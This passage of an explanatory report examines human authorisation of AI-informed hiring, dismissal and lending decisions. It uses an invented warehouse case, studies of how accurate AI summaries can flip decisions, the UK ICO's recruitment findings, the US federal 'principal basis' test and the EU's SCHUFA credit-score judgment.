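# Human authorisation of consequential decisions informed by AI outputs

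## From an AI summary to a job or loan refused

Employers and lenders use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to hire, dismiss or lend to. A system takes in a CV, a personnel file or a loan application and produces a score, rank, classification, summary or recommendation, which someone then uses to make the decision. Any such product is an *AI output*, and the original documents behind it are the *source record*. A *consequential decision* is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as hiring, dismissal or credit. That person is the *decision subject*, and the employer or lender using the system is the *deployer*.

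An AI output, such as a score of 41 out of 100, changes nothing for the decision subject until the *final action*, when the employer sends the rejection or ends the contract, or the lender turns down the application or releases the money. Some final actions are hard to see. If an employer invites the 50 highest-ranked applicants out of 1,000 and never goes back to the others, it has rejected those 950 people, even though nobody wrote to them or clicked "reject".

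### The path from record to refusal

Several steps usually lie between the record and the refusal, and the chance to intervene differs from one to the next.

| Step | Hiring or dismissal | Lending | What someone can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | CV, test answers, personnel file | Application form, bank statements, credit history | Correct the documents or add to them |
| AI output | Fit score, ranking or summary of the file | Credit score or summary of the application | Compare the output with the record |
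| Screening | Recruiters open the top of the ranking and leave the rest | Applications below a cut-off go no further | Read some or all of the cases below the line |
| Recommendation | "Interview", "reject", "dismiss" | "Approve", "decline", "approve a smaller sum" | Ask for reasons or more evidence |
| Sign-off | A named manager approves or refuses | A named loan officer approves or refuses | Refuse, change the outcome or postpone it |
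| Final action | The employer sends the rejection or ends the contract | The lender refuses or pays out | Halt the action before it takes effect |
| Effect on the person | Loss of a job, or of the chance of one | No loan, or a dearer one elsewhere | Ask the deployer to reconsider |

Few real processes run through all seven in order. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes hiring in practice well. The ICO contacted 37 employers about their tools and, according to the report's *Key findings* chapter, employers tended to use them early, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. In one example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Reading 10,000 applications at ten minutes each would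 take one recruiter about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, so it is tempting to use the ranking to choose which applications anyone reads.

Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and use software to screen out everyone who answers no. The ICO does not consider this a "decision", because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant. The legal protections can apply to a fit score, because producing one does involve evaluating the applicant.

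An AI output used early in a decision process can look less important than it is. In *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, Gray and Rice (2026) rate the risk of a workplace system on four factors: the data and inferences involved, the system's autonomy, the seriousness of the decision, and how close the output is to that decision. They wrote the guide for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, with help from experts at HR software vendors including Workday and LinkedIn. Much hiring involves an early screen that removes most applicants, and Gray and Rice concede in an endnote that such a screen can drive the outcome for those people, however far it is from a job offer.

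### Sign-off and later review

*Human authorisation*, or sign-off, is approval before the final action by a named person with power to refuse. *Later review* is reconsideration by a person after the final action, usually because the decision subject asked for it. Gray and Rice distinguish the two in their scale of authority for AI systems. At one level, which they illustrate with payroll processing, a system may prepare an action but a person must approve it in advance. At the next, which they illustrate with time-off requests, the system acts and a person checks afterwards. They place candidate rankings at a stricter level, where the system only advises and a person must carry out any consequential action by hand. They rule out fully automated dismissal.

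The timing of human review matters because some actions are hard to undo. An employer may have filled the post by the time it reconsiders a rejected applicant, and a house may have gone to another buyer before the lender approves a mortgage it first refused. Later review also depends on applicants knowing there is something to ask about. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it examined was too vague to tell candidates how employers were processing their data. Later review is still useful because applicants can bring evidence that was never in the record.

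A person can also sign off on a decision without being meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes a recruiting manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicked on every one of those rejections, the ICO classes them as *solely automated decisions*, the term in EU and UK data protection law for decisions without meaningful human involvement. The green candidates in the same round did get a human decision. The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

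*Nominal sign-off*, or rubber-stamping, is approval by someone who does not consider whether the output is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. The two often occur together but call for different remedies. The manager who glances at the reds may only need more time or fewer candidates. A manager with automation bias might read the whole application, notice that it is strong, and reject it anyway because the score was low, so more reading time would do little to help.

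### The warehouse case

The following case is invented. A warehouse worker's output has fallen, and a manager has to decide whether to dismiss the worker. An AI system condenses the 40-page personnel file to six lines, which cover the worker's role and length of service, the output target, the recent fall below it and the warnings that followed. Every line is accurate, but the summary omits a period of medical leave. The full file gives the dates of the leave, and comparing them with the output figures would show that the fall came after it. The manager can open the full file and has the power to refuse the dismissal. If the manager approves it, the personnel department sends the letter that ends the worker's employment.

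Gray and Rice's framework lists summarising performance records that bear on the job as an example of lower risk, because of the data involved. It lists a system that reviews past performance and recommends people for dismissal as an example of higher risk, because of the consequences. The warehouse summary fits neither category neatly, since it uses the data of the first example and has nearly the consequences of the second. Gray and Rice say that no single factor determines the risk, which is right here because six lines about the same worker would be harmless in a memo on training courses.

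A similar link with medical leave is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing the software company Workday over its screening tools. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports that in June a federal judge let one applicant's disability claim go ahead. The applicant alleges that the tools treat employment gaps that correlate with medical leave as a proxy for disability. The ruling does not establish that the tools do this.

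### How common such uses are

General adoption of AI is easier to measure than its use in decisions about people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms, found that 69% of the firms actively use AI. That figure covers use for any purpose, including drafting emails.

Published figures for hiring differ widely. Hale (2026), in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*, reported in September that most firms were not using AI to recruit. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), a trend briefing, reports that over 90% of employers filter applicants with automation. Both could be roughly right, since "automation" can include a yes-or-no question about work permits as well as a language model that grades CVs.

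The ICO studied fewer firms in more depth. It judged that 16 of its 37 employers were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, although most of the employers it spoke to thought they were unlikely to be doing so. The ICO had picked the 37 as likely users of automated tools, so the result can't be generalised to all employers. But the disagreement suggests that an employer's own description of its process is weak evidence of how much its managers decide. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

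Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates employees is widespread in some countries. The OECD's *AI and work* page reports that 76% of American managers say their firms provide at least ten of the 15 tools of this kind covered by its survey, while European firms most often provide three to five. Not all of these tools contribute to dismissals, but they produce the sort of output figures found in the warehouse worker's file.

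In lending, an overview from the European Banking Authority, EBA (2025), lists creditworthiness assessment, credit scoring and document summarisation among banks' uses of AI. By spring 2026 the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, included a standard question on which AI techniques each bank used to assess creditworthiness. The options ranged from conventional supervised learning, where a model learns from past labelled cases, to agentic AI, which can take actions with a high degree of autonomy. AI use in lending is established enough for the regulator to track it by technique. None of these surveys measures how many individual refusals depend on an AI output.

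A count of firms can also understate the effect on one person, because many firms buy the same product. Shaping Tomorrow summarises a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The researchers found racial disparities that the vendor's own aggregated audits had missed, and a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%. When employers share an algorithm, an applicant it marks down at one employer may get the same result at the next.

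### Where the legal idea came from

The rule that a machine should not decide alone dates from France's data protection law of January 1978. That law forbade courts to base any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled the person's character. It was milder for public bodies and companies, which could use such processing but not as the *sole* basis of a decision. The milder rule spread to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their performance at work or creditworthiness. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept the word "solely". It prohibits such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and its safeguards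 include the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Since February 2026, however, UK law has allowed most solely automated decisions if the organisation applies the safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, as the ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report explains.

### Two disputes

"Solely" leaves open what counts as the decision, and two accounts of the same dismissal can differ widely. Andon Labs ran a shop in San Francisco with an AI agent called Luna as its manager, and one employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 scheduled shifts. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that Luna fired the employee. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026), which draws on reports of the shop's internal logs, describes a longer sequence. Lab staff prompted Luna to check the attendance records, and Luna first recommended a formal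 warning. A human manager then described earlier conversations about the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

One could place that decision in Luna's recommendation, in the manager's prompting or in the staff's final step, and the law has no single answer. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Guidance for US federal agencies uses a *principal basis* test, which depends on whether the AI output in fact supplies the justification for the decision. In the warehouse case, the decision to be judged could be either the six lines or the dismissal letter.

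The other dispute is whether a person must authorise a consequential decision even if the model is accurate. Some argue that a person always must, because the person affected is entitled to the judgment of someone who can understand the case and answer for the result. Others would give the decision to whichever decider makes fewer mistakes, human or machine, because a compulsory sign-off that adds errors hurts the people it is meant to protect. A third view is that individual reviewers are too weak a safeguard to rely on, and that the law should instead make the employer or lender justify the whole process and answer for its results.

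## How a summary changes the decision made from it

The manager in the warehouse case will probably read the six-line summary before the 40-page personnel file, and may read nothing else. The choice of those six lines therefore shapes the decision even when every one of them is true, though it would hardly matter if the manager read the whole file. The best measurements of this effect come from financial documents, product reviews and search results, so applying them to dismissals and loans takes some care.

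### How an accurate summary can mislead

A six-line summary has room for perhaps ten of the several hundred facts that a 40-page file may contain. An AI system can't easily judge which facts are most important unless its instructions explain what the summary is for. The worker's output target, shortfall and warnings are obvious choices, but a period of medical leave that has already ended looks like routine administration. It becomes important only when someone asks why the worker's output fell.

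Other facts matter because they change how one should read the rest. A summary of a credit history might list two missed payments but leave out the bank's letter accepting that its error caused them. The letter makes sense only alongside the missed payments, so a system that chooses facts one at a time will tend to keep the payments and drop the letter.

Summaries can also change the tone of a document. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had AI models summarise product reviews and media interviews. They used another model to label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases. Some of those differences are probably labelling errors, since the labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings only 92% of the time in a test on 500 reviews.

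It can also be debatable whether a change of tone is a distortion. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the example of a customer who praises a tablet's price and apps, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. The summary concentrates on the faults. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative. Since the customer was returning the tablet, the summary's negative tone may reflect their opinion more accurately than the neutral rating does.

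A fact's position in a document can affect whether it reaches the summary. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and measured how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the opening third than to the middle. The test is crude because it ignores the final third and because many writers put the important material first anyway. But if an employer keeps personnel files in date order, a document's position reflects when it was filed, not how much it matters. With the newest papers on top, the warehouse worker's warnings would come before the medical leave.

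Different models also summarise the same record differently. In the earlier version of the paper, Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini changed the tone of 34.5% of product reviews, while Meta's Llama-3-8B changed 14.5%. Two workers with identical files could therefore get different summaries if their employers bought different software.

In the warehouse case, the omission alone could change the decision. On their own, the summary's six lines make a reasonable case for dismissal. If the manager knew about the leave, they would have reason to ask whether illness explains the fall in performance, whether whoever issued the warnings took it into account, and whether the worker needs more time to recover. They might well refuse to sign, even though their standards hadn't changed.

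Checking the summary for errors would not reveal the omission, because each of its six lines would match the file. To find it, a checker has to read the file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, and ask which facts might have changed the decision.

### Measuring the change in financial filings

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (June 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues measured how often a summary changes the decision made from it in investment analysis. They use the term *information fidelity* for how well a summary preserves the decision that the full source supports. An accurate summary can have low information fidelity if it omits something that would have changed the reader's mind.

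The study used 300 management discussions from the quarterly reports that large American companies file with the US securities regulator, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. An AI model reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Another model then read either the full document or the bullets, and estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns as the decision-maker, so no person made any of these decisions.

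The study's main measure is the *decision flip rate*, the share of documents for which the most probable outcome changes after summarising:

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of documents for which } b_i \neq a_i}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $a_i$ is the most probable outcome after reading the full source of document $i$, and $b_i$ is the most probable outcome after reading its compressed version.

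A decision-maker can also become much less confident without changing the decision. *Total variation distance* captures this by adding up the changes in probability across the outcomes and halving the total:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_c, p_s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|p_c(v) - p_s(v)\right|$$

Here $p_s(v)$ and $p_c(v)$ are the probabilities given to outcome $v$ after reading the source and the summary, respectively. Suppose the source leads to probabilities of 20% for bear, 50% for neutral and 30% for bull, and the summary leads to 10%, 40% and 50%. The changes are 10, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.20, and the decision changes from neutral to bull. If the probabilities had gone from 10%, 70% and 20% to 10%, 50% and 40%, the distance would again be 0.20, but the decision would still be neutral.

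AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would flip even without a summary. To measure how many, Lee and colleagues had the decision models reread the full documents. Rereading flipped the decision for 7.0% of the quarterly filings, whereas an ordinary summary flipped it for 31.5%. The average total variation distance rose from 0.050 to 0.153. If the rereading rate is treated as noise, summarising changed the decision for roughly one filing in four. For earnings calls, the flip rate rose from 5.7% to 24.9%.

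In a smaller test on 150 documents, allowing longer summaries of up to 40 bullets reduced the average shift in probabilities, but decisions still flipped much more often than they did on rereading the same document. If an employer asked for twelve lines about the warehouse worker instead of six, the summary might still omit the medical leave.

A decision that changes when someone reads a summary instead of the full document isn't necessarily a mistake, because the decision made from the full document could be wrong. In share forecasting, one can wait a quarter to see which decision was right. In a dismissal, the file is the evidence, and an employer would struggle to defend a decision that the complete file doesn't support.

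### Lost context

Lee and colleagues examined what the summaries were losing by breaking each document into single facts and having an AI model sort them into headline facts, context and boilerplate. A headline fact might be that sales rose. A context fact, such as that the rise came from a one-off order, changes how to interpret the headline. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly filings but only 9% of those in their summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

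The ordinary instructions probably contributed to this. They required exactly 20 bullets with one fact in each, so giving a caveat its own bullet meant leaving out a headline.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the missing context had caused the flips. They took summaries that had flipped a decision, added back context facts the summaries had dropped, and had the decision model read them again. For quarterly filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%, so the improvement didn't come only from having more text. For earnings calls the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19–27%.

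Lost context therefore causes some flips, but it can't be the only cause, since 63% of the flipped filing decisions stayed flipped even with context restored. The choice of summarising model also changed decisions. When four models summarised the same documents, each pair led to the same decision about 75% of the time on average. Some models tended to make the decision-maker more pessimistic about a company, and others more optimistic.

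### Repairs

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of compressing the documents, all with a similar limit on length.

| Method | How it works | Filings flipped | Earnings calls flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | The decision model rereads the full source | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | One model picks the 20 most important facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Chunking | The model summarises the document piece by piece | 30.1% | 29.8% |
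| Token pruning (LLMLingua) | Software deletes words that carry little information | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| Token pruning (LongLLMLingua) | A version of the same software for long documents | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Merging | One model combines summaries from two others | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Contextualisation | The instructions ask for caveats and comparisons alongside each point | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Agentic context compression | An AI agent checks two contextualised summaries against the source and picks one | 19.5% | 19.9% |

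The last method had the lowest flip rates. Two models each write a summary intended to keep the context. An agent looks for places where the two disagree, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It then chooses the summary that exaggerates less or, if they are close, the one that covers more of the important material. The agent may not edit either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to remove context.

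In an earnings call, for example, the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary presented Golden Dome and munitions as the main new source of growth and omitted the warning. The other kept both qualifications. The decision model was neutral when given the full transcript or the second summary, but bullish when given the first. The agent picked the second summary without seeing any of those decisions.

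Much of the benefit came from better instructions. Contextualisation, which needs only one model and one pass, showed no statistically significant difference from the full agentic method. Its prompt described the decision the reader would make and directed the model to preserve whatever affected that decision. An employer could similarly tell the model that the summary will inform a possible dismissal and ask for anything in the file that might explain the poor performance.

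The agentic method looks for disagreements between two summaries, so if both models omit the medical leave from their summaries of a personnel file, the method will miss it. Even with the best method, summarising flipped about one decision in five.

Other repairs have had side effects or failed. Among the 18 methods in the earlier paper by Alessa and colleagues, one gave each third of the source an equal share of the summary. With Llama-3-8B on product reviews, this improved coverage of the text as a whole, but the share of summaries favouring the opening over the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Telling the same model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the tone didn't reduce the share of summaries with a changed tone, which went from 14.5% to 15.2%.

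The 31.5% figure should not be applied to human managers or loan officers, because the decision models used only the text they were given, while a manager may know the worker, ask a colleague or open the file. A person may also read a summary less carefully than a model does. The method of measurement can still be applied to people. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar idea with both people and AI agents, judging market commentaries by the investment decisions that readers make from them.

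An employer could use closed cases to test how a summary changes decisions. For each case, one manager would decide from the full file and another from the summary, and the employer would count how often their decisions differed. Two people often disagree about the same evidence, so the employer would also need to count how often two managers who had both read the full file reached different decisions. Without that comparison, it would attribute ordinary disagreement to the summary.

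### Evidence from people

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% of cases for those who read the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

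This is good evidence that a misleading summary can change a person's choice, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers deliberately chose cases in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. In the earlier version's product-review data, each of the four models made that kind of change in only about 4% of summaries. Multiplying 4% by the 32-point difference gives an average effect of a little over one percentage point. This estimate leaves out shifts in the opposite direction, including the most common change in the product reviews, from positive to neutral.

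UC San Diego announced that customers are "32% more likely to buy" after reading a chatbot's summary. This claim generalises from selected cases and confuses percentage points with percentages. A rise from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely.

The experiment doesn't correspond directly to decisions about employment or credit. People can say they would buy a headlamp without spending any money or having to justify their answer. The lead author, Abeer Alessa, told Live Science (*Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*) that similar shifts could affect how people perceive applicants when AI summarises student profiles for school admissions. This seems plausible, and admissions decisions are close to hiring decisions, but the experiment didn't test it. It also didn't compare AI summaries with human ones, as one of the paper's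 reviewers pointed out. A personnel officer who had ten minutes to summarise a 40-page file might also omit the medical leave.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which people could also see the source material. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had instructed the summarising model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, using only information already in the results.

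The summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, a modest effect equal to roughly a quarter of the usual spread between people's answers. Summaries of the harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about a third of a point each. Summaries of the benefits had smaller effects on those two measures, and these could have been due to chance. Putting the summary at the top had a small additional effect on attitudes and no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

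Everyone in Xu and colleagues' study had the balanced results on the same page as the summary. The summary added no facts but still changed opinions. In the warehouse case, giving a manager access to the full file may therefore not cancel out the effect of a one-sided summary, even if the manager looks at some of the file. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. If that holds at work, a manager in a distant office would be more susceptible than the worker's own supervisor.

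These findings have limits. The summaries were one-sided by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries are one-sided. Participants couldn't click through to the full articles, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. They were giving opinions about food and water, and their answers affected no applicant or employee. The study also didn't test whether people follow an explicit AI recommendation, which other experiments have tested.

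### Summaries in financial work

Summaries can improve decisions too. MIT News reports on research in which investors who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise earnings calls earned higher returns than those who didn't. Experienced investors received more technical summaries, and beginners received simpler ones. CXO Advisory describes what appears to be the same research and says the comparison group received the raw transcripts. That is a fair comparison for many real decisions, because people often skim or misunderstand long documents. A loan officer with a clear summary may judge an application better than one with 60 pages of bank statements and no time to read them. But average returns can improve even if some decisions are seriously wrong, because an investor can offset a bad decision with a good one elsewhere. Better decisions about other applicants don't help a borrower who was wrongly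 rejected.

Summaries also influence what people ask. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that gave investors an AI summary of a company's annual report during virtual conference calls. Investors asked 46% more questions than those on comparison companies' calls, and their questions were more closely related to the topics in the summary. The study's 2025 abstract adds that more of the questions came from less experienced investors and that managers gave longer answers.

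More questions would be welcome before a dismissal, but the summary might also influence what the manager asks. A manager who has read six lines about output and warnings will probably ask the worker about those, and the medical leave might then come up only if the worker mentions it. The field experiment can't confirm this, because it counted questions and did not follow any decision about a person.

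*The Wall Street Journal* adds three AI-generated bullet points called "Key Points" to some articles, with a button that explains the feature, as Roush (2025) describes in *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*. Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp study these summaries in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Media*, whose design LeCompte (2026) describes in *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*. The researchers examine share trading and returns after 1,734 *Journal* articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third of the articles had an AI summary. In a separate experiment, graduate business students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary and were then tested on what they remembered.

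The market data come from real investors with money at stake, unlike the data from the shopping and search experiments. But articles with summaries may differ from those without. If editors were more likely to add summaries to major stories, for example, those stories would probably cause more trading anyway. The student experiment avoids this problem through random assignment, but it measures memory rather than decisions. Memory still matters when a manager reads a file on Monday and decides on Friday. Neither the market data nor the student experiment can show how often a summary would cause someone to miss out on a job or a loan.

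Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from a working system. They also tested summaries in a commercial share-forecasting product used by institutional investors, measuring how well its predicted ranking of companies matched the ranking of actual returns in the following quarter. With the agentic method, the match was 8.3% better than with the original documents and 23.8% better than with ordinary summaries. These figures imply that forecasts were about 12% worse with ordinary summaries than with the full documents. The ordinary summaries had lost information that helped to predict returns, so the flips here were harmful.

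As a safeguard, the product now uses the agentic method when a summary leads to a different forecast from the full document. If that doesn't settle the difference, it keeps the original document. This is practical because a machine can read both versions every time. A manager who did the same would have to read all 40 pages of the worker's file to find out whether the six-line summary was safe to use.

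## Whether the decision lies in the AI output or in the final action

An accurate summary can change a decision by leaving something out, which is a reason to regulate the summary. But the worker in the warehouse case loses the job only when the dismissal letter goes out, and a summary that nobody acts on does no harm. Governments and courts have taken both approaches. US federal guidance focuses on the final action and what justified it. The EU's highest court has held that a credit score can already be the decision, even if a bank employee takes the final action. The choice affects which company has legal duties and whom the decision subject can ask for an explanation.

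### The case for judging the final action

A training officer could use the same six lines about the warehouse worker to choose a refresher course, and a manager could use them to decide on a dismissal. A rule covering all such summaries would have to treat both uses alike, so it would either burden the training officer with safeguards meant for dismissals or give the worker facing dismissal too little protection. A rule for dismissals applies whenever someone's job is at stake, whatever documents the manager used.

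The final action is also easier to identify. Suppose one system summarises the file, another turns the summary into a risk score, and a third turns the score into a recommendation to dismiss. There is only one dismissal, but people could argue at length about which of the three outputs was "the decision".

The person who takes the final action can also answer for the result. The manager can hear the worker's side, give reasons and refuse to sign. If the law treated the AI summary as the decision, the manager could claim that the matter was already settled when the summary arrived, and the software company could reply that it had only condensed a file.

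This view can require more than a signature. If a signature were enough, an employer could satisfy the requirement by hiring someone to click "approve" all day. The US federal government has developed a fairly detailed, stricter version, under which the basis for the approval also matters.

### The principal basis test

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that it merged two Biden-era categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects safety, into a single category of "high-impact" AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office, explains how the memorandum applies to hiring. He quotes its definition, under which a use of AI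 is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including access to employment and credit.

Hiring and dismissal plainly have a significant effect, so most of the argument will be about "principal basis". Kupor has agencies work through three steps:

1. Check whether M-25-21 presumes the use to be high-impact. Its list includes pre-employment screening, hiring, termination and recommending disciplinary action.
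2. Identify what in fact supplies the justification for the decision in the documented workflow.
3. Consider what else the use requires, such as keeping the original documents accessible to the official who decides.

An agency can rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact if documented facts show that the AI output isn't a principal basis for the decision or action. One of its officials must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. If the use remains high-impact, the agency may still go ahead, but it must follow minimum risk management practices or ask that officer to waive some of them.

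Kupor writes of the second step that the inquiry "is functional, not formal." An AI output can be a principal basis for a decision even if a person formally approved the result, but not if it merely informs a decision that the record justifies independently. Human oversight doesn't exempt a use by itself. The official has to review the evidence, evaluate the reasoning and give the decision a justification of its own.

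Kupor applies this to candidate summaries. A summary is generally not a principal basis if it refers back to the applicant's documents and the official reviews the whole package and uses it to justify the decision. The official should also be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If officials in practice "ratify AI outputs" without reviewing the record, the summary is a principal basis, whatever the procedure is called. The same is true if an official rejects an applicant in writing by only restating the system's reasons, without checking them against the application.

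Each score must also be traceable to the scoring plan the agency adopted and to the applicant's own answers, so that an official can confirm that the plan yields that score. If nobody can reconstruct how the system arrived at a score, Kupor considers the score likely to be a principal basis for the decision, even if an official certifies it. Many commercial fit scores would probably not meet this condition.

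The memo covers only federal agencies and gives applicants no enforceable rights, and M-25-21 overrides it where the two conflict. Kupor wrote it to encourage agencies to use more AI, and it begins with a warning that they may be losing efficiency and quality by holding back. But the test doesn't depend on who the employer is, so one can try it on a private warehouse.

### Four uses of the warehouse summary

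| Use of the summary | What justifies the dismissal | Is the summary a principal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed unread | The personnel file, or whatever else the manager relied on | No |
| Read beside the file | The file, if the manager would decide the same way without the summary | Not if the review of the file is genuine |
| Read instead of the file | The six lines | Yes, despite the manager's signature |
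| Triggers dismissal automatically | The six lines and the rule that acts on them | Yes |

A manager who reads only the six-line summary might think about it for an hour and sign reluctantly. The summary is still a principal basis for the decision, because thinking about it longer doesn't reveal what else is in the file. This seems the right result, and a test based only on whether the manager had thought about the case would not produce it.

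Reading the summary beside the file is harder to classify. A manager who only checks that the summary's six lines match the file won't notice that the summary omits the medical leave, but can still write reasons that cite the personnel file throughout and never mention the AI system.

Kupor's requirement to review the entire package deals with this better than his requirement to verify the AI's reasons. The condition that the official would reach the same result from the source documents is better still, but nobody can observe this directly in a single case because the manager has already read the summary. A test on closed cases would show how often summaries change decisions, but not whether this dismissal was one of those decisions.

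### A credit score as a decision

The leading authority for treating the AI output as the decision is the EU court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* reproduces and discusses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and whose behaviour it knows.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that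 its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The court divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

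The court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble mentions "a measure" that evaluates someone, and the court considered the concept broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The automation condition was easily met because software produced the score. To assess the effect on OQ, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It concluded that the score affected her significantly and that calculating it was therefore a decision.

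Noguera points out that a bank employee made the final refusal. Before the judgment, companies generally believed that such a human step kept them outside Article 22. The court's approach largely removes that defence. Once the score counts as the decision, it matters whether a person took part in producing it, and nobody had. The employee's role matters only as evidence of how closely the bank followed the score.

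The court also explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have nobody to get the meaningful information from that the GDPR entitles people to about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to provide it but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use it to get around Article 22.

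Under the judgment, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if it falls under one of Article 22's exceptions and comes with the required safeguards. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which they had seriously doubted.

Genicot welcomes the result but identifies an awkward consequence: the same score is a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Employers and insurers also use credit scores.

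SCHUFA is therefore closer to the principal basis test than it first appears. The court held that a score is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, and establishing that means examining what happens at the bank. Kupor would ask much the same thing. The main difference is that the federal test puts the resulting duties on the agency that acts on the output, whereas SCHUFA puts them on the company that produced it.

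### The UK test, candidate by candidate

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO regards this as a clarification, since its guidance had long treated token human involvement as no involvement.

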